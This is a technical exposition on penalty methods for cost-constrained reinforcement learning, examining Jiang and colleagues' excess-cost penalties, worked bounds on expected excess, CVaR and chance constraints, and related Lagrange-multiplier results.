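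The pseudocode for both of Jiang and colleagues' algorithms penalizes the whole cost rather than only the excess, and they describe using the same algorithm for average-cost and CVaR limits. Their CVaR experiments may therefore not have tested the excess penalty, which would limit how much those experiments can support the theorem on expected excess.

They also propose a constant penalty for each violating episode, which corresponds to a chance constraint. The agent pays λ(t + 1)/γ^t at the crossing step and λ/γ^t at every later step. If the steps run from 0 to T and the crossing happens at step k, the discounted total is

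λ(k + 1) + λ(T − k) = λ(T + 1).

The paper has λT, which appears to be an error and changes only the constant. It matters more that every episode runs to step T, because if the robot can end an episode early by reaching the goal, the total penalty depends on the episode's length. A single penalty of λ/γ^t at the crossing step t avoids this problem because its discounted value is always λ.

The table compares the total penalties for c = 4, in units of λ, assuming the constant penalty is applied only once, at the crossing.

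| Penalty | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 | D = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the excess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| On the whole cost of a violating episode | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Constant per violating episode | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| On all cost | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Once an agent has crossed the threshold, the constant penalty gives it no further reason to limit the cost, whereas the other three penalties subtract another λ from the reward for each additional unit of cost.

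### Why a penalty on average cost is different

The penalty on all cost in the last row subtracts λE[D] from the expected reward. A Lagrangian method for a limit on average cost applies the same penalty when its multiplier is fixed. This penalty doesn't require tracking the accumulated cost, because it penalises each unit of cost equally whenever it occurs, but it can favour the policy with more excess cost.

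Let c = 4 and compare two policies with the same expected reward. The steady policy has a cost of 4 in every episode. The gamble has a cost of 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Mean cost | Expected excess over 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 0 |
| Gamble | 2 | 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 |

A penalty on average cost subtracts 4λ from the steady policy's reward and 2λ from the gamble's, so it favours the gamble for every positive weight λ, by a margin that grows with λ. The excess penalty subtracts nothing from the steady policy's reward and 1.6λ from the gamble's, so it favours the steady policy.

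In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, the 2024 conference version of their paper, Jiang, Mai and colleagues make the broad claim that raising their penalty "always guarantees a feasible policy", meaning one that satisfies the constraint. They say that primal-dual methods, which adjust a multiplier during training, lack this guarantee.

The two policies support the claim when the limit is on expected excess. If they are the only ones available and the budget is below 1.6, penalizing average cost doesn't produce a feasible policy at any weight, but penalizing excess does at any positive weight. With other rewards, the weight on excess would have to be large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by violating the limit.

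But the theorem that Jiang and colleagues cite for their claim concerns the average limit, E[D] ≤ c, and here a penalty on average cost has a guarantee of its own. Let m be the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves, assume m < c, and let R_m be the expected reward of such a policy. Let Ψ* be the highest expected reward of any policy, whatever its cost. The policy that maximises reward minus λ times average cost does at least as well on this objective as the cheapest policy, so its expected cost satisfies

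Ψ* − λE[D] ≥ R_m − λm, and therefore E[D] ≤ m + (Ψ* − R_m)/λ.

For a large enough λ the right-hand side is at most c.

An example in the conference paper shows this. An agent with a threshold of 4 chooses among three routes. Two earn 8 points and cost 5 units each, and the third earns 3 points and costs 3 units. The agent must choose each route with probability at least 0.1. Under the average-cost penalty, it prefers the third route when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 2.5. Jiang and colleagues report a safe policy from λ = 2.6. Their whole-cost penalty leaves the third route unpenalised, so the agent prefers it when 3 > 8 − 5λ, or λ > 1, and they report a safe policy from λ = 1.1. Both penalties lead to the same policy, with an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8).

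Jiang and colleagues count the lower weight as an advantage of their method. The weight is lower because the method adds a fixed penalty for crossing the threshold. Without it, the penalty on excess would subtract only λ points from the reward for a route with a cost of 5, so the agent would not switch until λ exceeded 5, twice the weight that the average-cost penalty needs.

The word "always" is also too strong for the average limit. Suppose the agent can choose only between the gamble and a policy that costs 5 with probability 0.3 and 4 otherwise, again with equal rewards. The second policy has a mean cost of 4.3, so it breaks an average limit of 4, which the gamble meets. But its expected excess is only 0.3, compared with 1.6 for the gamble, and its violating episodes add 1.5 to the mean cost, compared with 2 for the gamble. Both the excess penalty and the whole-cost penalty therefore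 favor the second policy at every positive weight. Jiang and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that some policy never exceeds the threshold. Its formula also divides by zero, and so gives no finite weight, if some policy costs exactly c in every episode, as the steady policy does.

### Excess of the average and average of the excess

A penalty that starts only above the threshold can still miss the tail if it acts on the mean. Compare

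(E[D] − c)^+ and E[(D − c)^+].

The function (x)^+ is often called a hinge because its graph is flat up to 0 and then bends upwards. If the hinge is applied after averaging, low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones before the comparison with c. For the gamble, this gives (2 − 4)^+ = 0, whereas computing each episode's excess over c first and then averaging gives 1.6.

The average of the excess, E[(D − c)^+], is always at least as large as the excess of the average, (E[D] − c)^+. They are equal when all episodes lie on the same side of the threshold, because there are then no episodes below it to offset those above. Only the average of the excess can be turned into a reward for single episodes, because (E[D] − c)^+ depends on all the episodes together.

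Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared limiting mean cost with limiting expected excess in a simulated driving task with a cost budget of 25. Their algorithm adjusts the penalty weight, a multiplier, instead of fixing it. They trained some variants with one fixed budget and others with random budgets, and averaged the results over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Limit on | Running cost in the state | Budget in training | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 |
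|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | No | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Mean cost | Yes | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Mean cost | Yes | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Excess | Yes | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Excess | Yes | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Adding the running cost to the state did not reduce violations while the limit still applied to the mean cost. Violations fell sharply when the limit applied to excess cost instead. Part of that drop reflects a stricter requirement, since the excess limit allowed almost no cost above 25, while the mean limit allowed an average of 25. The mean cost fell along with the violations. The agents earned less reward as a result, by 6.7 points with a fixed budget and 0.7 with random budgets.

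## How does the penalty weight bound the excess cost?

The expected excess that remains under a penalty weight λ is at most a fixed amount of reward divided by λ. Jiang and colleagues prove this as Theorem 3.8 of their 2023 paper, which became Theorem 3.6 in the conference version. The fixed amount is the difference between two rewards:

- the unconstrained optimum Ψ*, the highest expected reward of any policy when costs are ignored;
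- the zero-violation optimum Ψ̄, the highest expected reward among policies that never exceed the threshold c.

The reward gap Ψ* − Ψ̄ is the reward the agent would lose if it had to avoid every violation. With c = 2, the ridge route earns 86 points but sometimes exceeds the threshold, while the gravel route earns 70 and never does, so the gap is 16 points.

Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, X(π) for its expected excess E[(D − c)^+], and π_λ for a policy that maximises R(π) − λX(π). The theorem has two parts. First, π_λ also solves the constrained problem

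maximise R(π) subject to X(π) ≤ β^λ

for some budget β^λ. Second, this budget lies between 0 and (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ.

### Why the penalised optimum solves a constrained problem

The budget in the theorem is the excess of the optimal policy itself, β^λ = X(π_λ). With this choice π_λ meets the limit exactly, and it remains to show that no other policy within the limit earns more. Suppose some policy π did. Then

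1. R(π) > R(π_λ), because π earns more;
2. X(π) ≤ X(π_λ), because π is within the budget;
3. −λX(π) ≥ −λX(π_λ), from line 2, because λ is positive;
4. R(π) − λX(π) > R(π_λ) − λX(π_λ), from lines 1 and 3.

Line 4 contradicts the choice of π_λ as the policy with the highest penalised reward, so no such π exists.

The argument does not depend on any property of Markov decision processes, and it long predates their use in constrained reinforcement learning. Everett published it in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, which calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate the result for arbitrary functions on an arbitrary set. If a point maximises a function minus weighted resource use, it also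 maximises the function among all points that use no more of each resource. In the theorem, the resource is excess cost.

The designer learns the budget β^λ only after picking λ and running the optimisation to get π_λ. Jiang and colleagues' wording also suggests that one budget serves every optimal policy for a given λ. That is false when two optimal policies have different excesses. The one with less excess also has less reward, so it is not the best policy within a budget equal to the other's excess. In their proof, they avoid the problem by fixing one optimal policy and using its excess as the budget.

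### Where the bound comes from

The second part compares π_λ with a policy π̄ that attains the zero-violation optimum. Since π̄ never exceeds the threshold, it pays no penalty, and its penalised reward is simply Ψ̄. Then

1. R(π_λ) − λX(π_λ) ≥ Ψ̄, because π_λ has the highest penalised reward of all policies, including π̄;
2. R(π_λ) ≤ Ψ*, because no policy earns more than the unconstrained optimum;
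3. Ψ* − λX(π_λ) ≥ Ψ̄, from lines 1 and 2;
4. X(π_λ) ≤ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ, after rearranging and dividing by λ.

The agent can gain at most Ψ* − Ψ̄ points by violating the constraint, so it will not accept a larger penalty. Each unit of excess is penalized by λ points, so the excess is at most (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ units, and doubling λ halves this bound.

The bound falls as λ rises, but does the excess itself? A comparison between two weights shows that it never increases. Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013), in *Penalty Methods*, a set of lecture notes on optimisation, prove this for penalties in general. Let π₁ be optimal for λ₁ and π₂ for a larger weight λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

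R(π₁) − λ₁X(π₁) ≥ R(π₂) − λ₁X(π₂),
R(π₂) − λ₂X(π₂) ≥ R(π₁) − λ₂X(π₁).

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(X(π₁) − X(π₂)) ≥ 0, so X(π₂) ≤ X(π₁). The first line then gives R(π₂) ≤ R(π₁), so the reward never rises either.

A designer can therefore search for a weight by raising λ gradually from 0 until the policy is feasible, or by lowering it from a large value if the policy is too cautious, as Jiang and colleagues suggest. Their own algorithms only lower λ, multiplying it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in a batch of recent episodes is below the threshold, until it reaches a preset minimum. This rule can't correct an initial weight that is too small. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the initial weight and the minimum may need tuning for each environment.

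### The six-state example

The conference paper's six-state example with three routes shows how close the bound comes to the actual excess. The two risky routes earn 8 points at a cost of 5, the safe route earns 3 points at a cost of 3, and the threshold is 4.

If we first ignore the paper's rule that the agent must choose every route with probability at least 0.1, then Ψ* = 8 and Ψ̄ = 3, so the gap is 5 and the bound is 5/λ. A risky route exceeds the threshold by 1 unit, so its penalised reward is 8 − λ, compared with 3 for the safe route. The agent therefore takes a risky route when λ is below 5 and the safe route when λ is above 5.

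| Weight λ | Optimal route | Expected excess | Bound 5/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| 2.5 | Risky | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Either | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Safe | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | Safe | 0 | 0.1 |

The bound is tight only at λ = 5, where the risky routes are still optimal and have an excess of exactly 1. No problem with a positive gap can have a tight bound at two different weights. A tight bound requires equality in line 2 of the proof, so the optimal policy must earn Ψ*. If the bound were tight at two weights, both optimal policies would earn Ψ*, but the one for the larger weight would have less excess. That policy would then have a higher penalised reward at the smaller weight too, so the other policy would not be optimal there.

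### Choosing a weight for a target

To guarantee an expected excess of at most β, the designer can turn the bound round and choose

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/β.

For a target of 0.1 in the six-state example, the formula gives λ = 50, although any weight above 5 removes the excess entirely. The formula overestimates the required weight tenfold because it includes the reward gap but not the amount of excess needed to obtain that extra reward.

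A designer who knows only the gap can't safely use a smaller weight. Suppose λ = 40 and the risky routes cost 4.12 units instead of 5. The penalty is then 40 × 0.12 = 4.8 points, which leaves a risky route with 3.2 points, slightly more than the safe one. The agent therefore takes the risky route, and its excess cost of 0.12 is above the target. The gap is still 5, so the formula gives the same weight for this problem as for the original one.

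A large weight can also reduce reward. With a budget of 0.1, the agent could take a risky route in one episode out of ten and earn 3.5 points on average, but at λ = 50 it always takes the safe route and earns 3. The formula guarantees that the policy meets the chosen budget, but the policy may not be the best one for that budget.

The guarantee extends to CVaR through the inequality CVaR_α(D) ≤ c + E[(D − c)^+]/(1 − α). Together the two bounds give

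CVaR_α(D) ≤ c + (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(λ(1 − α)).

With λ = 50 and α = 0.95, the CVaR in the six-state example is guaranteed to be at most 4 + 5/2.5 = 6. To guarantee a CVaR of at most k, the designer needs λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/((1 − α)(k − c)). The required weight grows quickly as the tail narrows. With the same gap and target, it is 250 at α = 0.99 and 2,500 at α = 0.999. Lowering the threshold c increases k − c, but it may also lower Ψ̄ and so widen the gap Ψ* − Ψ̄.

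Before training, the designer usually knows neither Ψ* nor Ψ̄, but the formula remains valid if the designer overestimates the gap between them. A low estimate of Ψ̄ is therefore safe, and the reward of any policy known never to exceed the threshold will do. Underestimating Ψ* can make the weight too small. Training an agent without penalties may produce such an underestimate, because the agent may miss the best route, so a ceiling derived from the reward function is safer. The grid robot can never earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal, and the gravel route earns 70, so the gap is at most 30. For β = 0.1 this gives a weight of 300, compared with 160 from the true gap of 16. The robot actually leaves the ridge once λ exceeds 16/1.9, or about 8.4, because the ridge has an expected excess of 1.9.

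*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a ceiling of this kind for a penalty on average cost. With rewards between 0 and R_max, it proves that the average cost exceeds its limit d by at most ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε. The proof again compares the penalised optimum with a feasible policy, whose penalised reward is at least 0. The penalty applies to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, (E[D] − d)^+, rather than to the expected excess, E[(D − d)^+].

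### When the optimisation stops short of the optimum

A learning algorithm seldom finds the exact optimum. Suppose it returns a policy π whose penalised reward is within ε points of the highest possible. Only line 1 of the second proof changes, to

R(π) − λX(π) ≥ Ψ̄ − ε,

and the same steps give

X(π) ≤ (Ψ* − Ψ̄ + ε)/λ.

The first part of the theorem weakens similarly, so a policy with no more excess than π can earn at most ε points more than π. In the six-state example with λ = 50, an error of half a point raises the bound on the excess from 0.1 to 0.11.

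The actual excess is much smaller. If the agent takes a risky route with probability q, its penalised reward is 3 − 45q, so with an error of 0.5, q is at most about 0.011. Each risky episode has 1 unit of excess, so the expected excess is also at most about 0.011.

A sharper bound accounts for the difference. Suppose that accepting violations never raises the reward above Ψ̄ by more than λ* points per unit of excess, so that every policy satisfies R(π) ≤ Ψ̄ + λ*X(π). Combined with the inequality above, this gives (λ − λ*)X(π) ≤ ε. For λ > λ*, therefore,

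X(π) ≤ ε/(λ − λ*).

This bound no longer contains the gap. In the example, λ* = 5 and the bound is exact, at 0.5/45, or about 0.011. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves the corresponding result for limits on averages, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. To use this bound, the designer needs to know λ*, which depends on the whole trade-off between reward and excess. The cruder bound requires only the two endpoints, Ψ* and Ψ̄.

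### Bounds for average cost and for the probability of a violation

The second proof requires only that the excess is never negative and is zero for a policy that never exceeds the threshold. The same bound therefore holds for any other penalised quantity with these properties. Jiang and colleagues use this to derive guarantees for average-cost and chance constraints from their whole-cost penalty, which subtracts λD in every episode that exceeds the threshold.

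Let W(π) be the contribution of the violating episodes to the mean cost, Σ P(τ)D(τ) over all episodes τ with D(τ) > c. (Jiang and colleagues call it a conditional expectation, but they do not divide by the probability of a violation.) If π_λ is now the optimal policy under the whole-cost penalty, then

W(π_λ) ≤ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ.

For a limit on average cost, E[D] ≤ c, the cost of the compliant episodes has to be added. Let S(π) be their contribution to the mean, so that E[D] = S(π) + W(π), and let

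φ* = c − max over π of S(π).

φ* is the room that the compliant episodes leave below the limit in the least favourable case. If W(π_λ) ≤ φ*, then E[D] ≤ (c − φ*) + φ* = c. The weight

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/φ*

is therefore large enough. In the six-state example, S is largest when the agent always takes the safe route, which gives S = 3 and φ* = 1. The formula asks for λ = 5.

If some policy spends exactly c in every episode, then S = c and φ* = 0, so the formula gives no finite weight. This happens with the gravel route when c = 2. The guarantee is then vacuous, even though the average limit holds at every weight in this example because both routes have a mean cost of 2.

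In other problems with φ* = 0, no finite weight works. Suppose the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, earns 3 + √a points, and has a cost of 5 with probability a and 4 otherwise. With c = 4, the whole-cost penalty subtracts 5λa. For any λ of at least 0.1, the best choice is a = 1/(100λ²), so the mean cost is 4 + 1/(100λ²), which is above 4 however large λ is.

The chance constraint P(D > c) ≤ 1 − α needs a shorter argument. Every violating episode costs more than c, so c × P(D > c) ≤ W(π_λ), and it is enough to choose

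λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/((1 − α)c).

This weight guarantees that the policy meets the limit, but not that it is the best policy that does. To guarantee the latter, Jiang and colleagues need a penalty that is the same for every violating episode. If a penalty of λ is applied once, when the episode's cost crosses c, the penalised quantity is P(D > c). Both parts of the theorem then hold with the probability of a violation in place of the excess, and that probability is at most (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ.

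For the six-state example, the table compares the weights that guarantee each limit with the weights at which the agent switches to the safe route.

| Penalty | Limit | Weight that guarantees the limit | Agent switches above |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the excess | E[(D − 4)^+] ≤ 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| On the whole cost of a violating episode | E[D] ≤ 4 | 5 | 1 |
| On the whole cost of a violating episode | P(D > 4) ≤ 0.1 | 12.5 | 1 |
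| Constant per violating episode | P(D > 4) ≤ 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| On all cost | E[D] ≤ 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

The last row uses the earlier bound for a penalty on average cost, E[D] ≤ m + (Ψ* − R_m)/λ, where the lowest-cost policy has cost m = 3 and reward R_m = 3. The whole-cost and average-cost penalties therefore need the same guaranteed weight for the average limit, although their switching weights differ.

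In the paper, the agent has to choose every route with probability at least 0.1, which doesn't change the switching weights. Above the switching weight, it takes each risky route with probability 0.1 and the safe one with probability 0.8, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. The paper's figure of 3.8 would require risky routes in 40% of episodes, which would make the expected reward 5 rather than the stated 4.

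Jiang and colleagues give a more general reason to expect lower weights with their penalty. They prove that, at the same weight, the optimal policy under an average-cost penalty has no more cost in its compliant episodes than the optimal policy under the whole-cost penalty. This is plausible because only the average-cost penalty applies to those episodes. They then suggest that the whole-cost policy offsets its extra cost in compliant episodes by violating the threshold less often, but this does not hold in general. In the earlier comparison, the whole-cost penalty selects the policy with smaller but more frequent violations, which exceeds the threshold in 30% of episodes, while the average-cost penalty selects the gamble, which exceeds it in 10%.

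With several cost limits, each with its own threshold and weight, the same comparison bounds the total penalty:

λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + … ≤ Ψ* − Ψ̄.

Here Ψ̄ is the highest reward of a policy that never exceeds any of the thresholds. Jiang and colleagues conclude that each excess X_k is at most (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ_k. The bound on the sum is stronger, because the penalties λ_k X_k together are at most the gap Ψ* − Ψ̄, so the excesses cannot all reach their individual bounds at once. If a robot has limits on damage and fuel, and the damage penalty equals half the gap, the fuel excess is at most half its own bound.

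### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that some policy never exceeds the threshold, because otherwise Ψ̄, the value the penalised optimum is compared with, is undefined. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption in a parenthesis in their appendix. It fails in their own example if the agent must choose every route with probability at least 0.1, because 20% of episodes then exceed the threshold whatever the weight. The expected excess is then at least 0.2, which is greater than the bound of 5/λ when λ is above 25.

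A designer could check that a zero-violation policy exists by setting the cost limit from observed behaviour, as *The Weakest Link* (2026) proposes for a worst-case limit on the reasoning of language models. The designer collects correct answers from a model trained by imitation and sets the limit at a high quantile of their costs, so that most of these answers comply. This is reasonable for text, because a model chooses every word and could in principle repeat a compliant answer. Observed compliance is weaker evidence for the grid robot, because a thousand compliant episodes may be partly luck and the same policy could still exceed the threshold after an unlucky series of slips.

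The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the globally optimal policy for the chosen weight. Other penalty guarantees share this assumption, including the one in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024). However, the proof of the bound on the excess only requires π_λ to have at least as high a penalised reward as the zero-violation policy π̄, so a locally optimal policy that meets this condition still obeys the bound.

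Large weights make the test harder to pass. Suppose the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated penalised reward, and its estimates of the excess are wrong by up to δ. The penalty multiplies this error by λ, so the chosen policy may fall short of the optimum by as much as 2λδ. With ε = 2λδ, the bound for approximate optima becomes

X(π) ≤ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ + 2δ.

Raising λ reduces the first term but not the second. If violations are rare, δ can be large compared with the target β, because a moderate number of sampled episodes may contain no violations.

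*CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the gradient estimates and make policies too cautious. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) lists poor exploration and numerical instability as further risks, and recommends the smallest sufficient penalty. The weight in the theorem is often much larger than that, as the value of 50 in the six-state example shows.

Jiang and colleagues tested fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 on their grid. The three largest gave high reward within the cost limit, while 0.001 gave results close to those without a penalty. The researchers describe this as consistent with their theory, but the test cannot confirm the bound on excess cost. It used the whole-cost penalty, and the algorithm also filtered out actions whose predicted total cost was above the threshold, so the penalty was not the only thing that kept costs down.

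Finally, the policy has to observe the accumulated cost. The two proofs also hold within a smaller set of policies, such as those that observe only the current cell, as long as the set contains a zero-violation policy and the optimisation finds the best policy in the set. But the gap may be much wider there. For example, suppose the robot has c = 4 and chooses between a shortcut through one last hazardous cell and a detour that loses 2 points. It arrives with 4 units of damage in 10% of episodes and with 2 units in the rest. If it observes its accumulated damage, it can avoid all violations by taking the detour only in that 10%, which loses 0.2 points on average. If it observes only its current cell, it has to take the detour every time and loses 2 points. The unconstrained optimum is the same in both cases, because a robot that ignores damage always takes the shortcut. The gap is therefore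 0.2 with the accumulated cost and 2 without it, so by the formula, guaranteeing the same excess requires ten times the weight when the robot observes only its current cell.

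## What happens as the penalty weight grows without limit?

As the penalty weight λ grows, the bound (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ tends to zero, and so does the optimal policy's excess. The bound is positive at every finite weight, although the excess in the six-state example was exactly zero above λ = 5. How fast the excess actually shrinks depends on how much reward the agent can gain from a very small excess.

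### The trade-off curve

Let V(β) be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected excess is at most β. V(0) equals the zero-violation optimum Ψ̄, because a policy with no expected excess exceeds the threshold with probability zero. V(β) never falls as β grows, and it levels off at Ψ* once β is large enough to allow an unconstrained optimal policy.

If the agent may randomise, the curve is concave, so it gets flatter as β grows. Let π₁ be the best policy for a budget β₁ and π₂ the best for β₂. Before each episode, the agent tosses a biased coin and follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise. Its expected excess is then at most pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂, and its expected reward is pV(β₁) + (1 − p)V(β₂). The best policy for the mixed budget does at least as well, so

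V(pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂) ≥ pV(β₁) + (1 − p)V(β₂).

The coin is convenient but not necessary. If the augmented state includes the step number, expected reward and expected excess are both linear in the occupancy measure, and a policy that randomises at each step can reproduce the mixture's occupancy measure. In the six-state example, without the minimum probability for each route, V(β) is 3 + 5β for β up to 1 and 8 for larger β. Without randomisation, V(β) would be 3 for β below 1 and 8 otherwise.

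A policy with excess β earns at most V(β), so finding the best penalised policy amounts to finding the budget that maximises V(β) − λβ. If β^λ is that budget, then for every β

V(β) ≤ V(β^λ) + λ(β − β^λ).

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope λ that touches the curve at β^λ and never lies below it. If the curve is smooth at β^λ, its slope there is therefore λ. A small increase in the permitted excess then adds λ points per unit, and the penalty subtracts the same amount. The curve is steepest at its left end, so a larger weight moves the touching point to the left.

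### How fast the excess falls

Setting β = 0 in the last inequality gives V(β^λ) − λβ^λ ≥ V(0), and therefore

β^λ ≤ (V(β^λ) − V(0))/λ.

The earlier proof replaced V(β^λ) with the larger quantity Ψ*, and the difference matters when the penalty weight λ is large. As λ grows, β^λ tends to zero. If V is continuous at zero, V(β^λ) then tends to V(0), so the numerator also shrinks and the excess falls faster than 1/λ.

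An earlier example shows a typical rate. The agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, earns 3 + √a points, and has a cost of 5 with probability a and 4 otherwise. With c = 4 the expected excess is a, so V(β) = V(0) + √β with V(0) = 3. The agent maximises √β − λβ. The derivative, 1/(2√β) − λ, is zero at

β^λ = 1/(4λ²).

| Weight λ | Excess 1/(4λ²) | Sharper bound 1/(2λ²) | Original bound 1/λ | Reward 3 + 1/(2λ) |
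|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 3.01 |

Doubling the weight divides the excess by four. The excess never reaches zero, because the square root is infinitely steep at β = 0, so a small enough excess always adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

How fast the excess shrinks as λ grows depends on the shape of the gain curve. If the gain is β^p instead of √β, with p between 0 and 1, the excess is (p/λ)^{1/(1−p)}. For p = 0.1, it falls roughly as 1/λ^1.11, only slightly faster than the original bound.

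The sharper bound is of little use before training because it depends on the trained policy's reward, which the designer can measure only afterwards. Suppose the trained grid robot earns 72 points on average, and the gravel route is known to earn 70 without any violation. If the trained policy is optimal for its weight, its excess is at most 2/λ, compared with the bound of 30/λ from the earlier ceiling of 100 points.

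Continuity at zero can fail when part of the reward requires some risk, however small. Suppose the agent in the last example gets one extra point whenever a is positive, so that it earns 4 + √a for a > 0 but still 3 for a = 0. The excess is again 1/(4λ²), which tends to zero as λ grows, but the reward tends to 4, while the best policy with no violation still earns 3.

### When a finite weight removes all excess

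With finitely many augmented states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Each one is a point on a graph of reward against excess. Randomised policies fill in the polygon spanned by these points, and V follows its upper boundary. The curve therefore consists of straight segments, and the first has a finite slope λ*. For every weight λ above λ*, the line of slope λ touches the curve only at β = 0, so the optimal policy has zero excess. A penalty with this property is called exact.

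The critical weight is the largest reward per unit of excess that any deterministic policy offers over the zero-violation optimum,

λ* = max (R(π) − Ψ̄)/X(π), over deterministic policies with X(π) > 0.

This gives 5 in the six-state example and 16/1.9, or about 8.4, for the choice between ridge and gravel.

Random slips can make λ* finite but very large. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 points more than a detour that never exceeds the threshold. The shortcut exceeds it, by 1 unit, only if the robot slips four times in a row, each time with probability 0.05. Its expected excess is 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, so the robot gives up the shortcut only when λ is larger than 2 / 0.00000625 = 320,000. At such weights the sampling errors discussed earlier would overwhelm the reward, and a designer would normally tolerate the remaining excess instead.

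If costs can take any value in an interval, the problem is no longer finite and there may be no exact weight. Let c = 4 and suppose the robot reaches its last choice with an accumulated cost spread evenly between 3 and 4. The shortcut adds 1 unit, so its excess e is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the detour loses 2 points. The robot takes the shortcut whenever λe < 2. For λ of at least 2, its expected excess is the integral of e from 0 to 2/λ, which is

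(1/2)(2/λ)² = 2/λ².

This is positive at every weight and falls at the same rate as in the square-root example, because the trade-off curve here is V(β) = V(0) + 2√(2β) until it levels off. In Jiang and colleagues' grid, a pit costs a random amount between 1 and 1.5, so overruns there can also be arbitrarily small.

### The same bound as a limit on the multiplier

The same inequality appears in the theory of constrained decision processes as an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier. The theory usually assumes Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meet the constraint with room to spare. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) considers episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If some policy meets every constraint with a margin of at least Ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most H/Ξ.

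*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound 2/(ξ(1 − γ)) for discounted rewards, where ξ is the margin. Both formulas divide a ceiling on total reward, H or 1/(1 − γ), by the margin. The factor of 2 only loosens the second bound.

For a limit on expected excess, the zero-violation policy π̄ plays the part of the strictly feasible policy. Its excess is 0, so with a budget β > 0 its margin is β. By strong duality, the optimal multiplier λ satisfies

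V(β) = max over π of {R(π) − λ(X(π) − β)} ≥ Ψ̄ + λβ,

where the inequality comes from inserting π̄. Hence

λ ≤ (V(β) − Ψ̄)/β ≤ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/β.

The standard result fixes the budget β and bounds the weight λ. Jiang and colleagues exchange the two, bounding the budget for a fixed weight. On the graph, both results mean that a concave curve is no steeper at β than the straight line from its left end to that point.

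The two papers use the bound for different purposes. Müller and colleagues need it to keep the multiplier in a fixed range during training, because their algorithm truncates any value above a preset maximum. Zaccaria and colleagues use it to limit how much the optimal reward can rise when the constraint is relaxed. With a multiplier λ, raising the budget by Δ increases the optimal reward by at most λΔ, which is again the inequality for the touching line.

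At a budget of exactly zero there is no margin, because no policy can have negative excess. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the bound becomes infinite. The square-root example has no finite multiplier at β = 0. A finite problem still has one because its trade-off curve is made of straight segments.

### A finite penalty for entering a failure state

*Safe Value Functions* proves that a finite penalty is enough in a setting where the agent must never enter a set of failure states. The agent pays a fixed penalty p if it fails, discounted in the same way as its reward. The proof relies on the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. It requires that

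- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the reward is bounded;
- the agent starts inside the viability kernel;
- once outside the kernel, the agent fails within a fixed time T_f, whatever it does.

There is then a finite p* such that, for every p > p*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem avoid failure and earn the highest reward any safe policy can earn, so in theory raising the penalty further does no harm.

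A finite penalty p is enough because an agent that leaves the kernel can collect only a bounded amount of reward before it fails, and it receives the penalty within T_f steps of leaving. Discounted to the moment of leaving, the penalty is at least γ^{T_f} p. Leaving later discounts the gain and the penalty by the same factor, so waiting does not make failure more attractive.

A delay of T_f multiplies the required penalty p* by 1/γ^{T_f}. With γ = 0.9, that factor is about 2.9 for a delay of 10 steps and about 38,000 for a delay of 100. *Safe Value Functions* gives the example of a robot on a shelf that loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end, but gains reward at the same rate while it falls off the edge. With the paper's values for the shelf, the speed and the discounting, p* is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. The paper therefore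 recommends placing the penalty on the earliest state from which failure is certain. Jiang and colleagues instead avoid the factor by dividing each penalty by γ^t, which cancels the discount.

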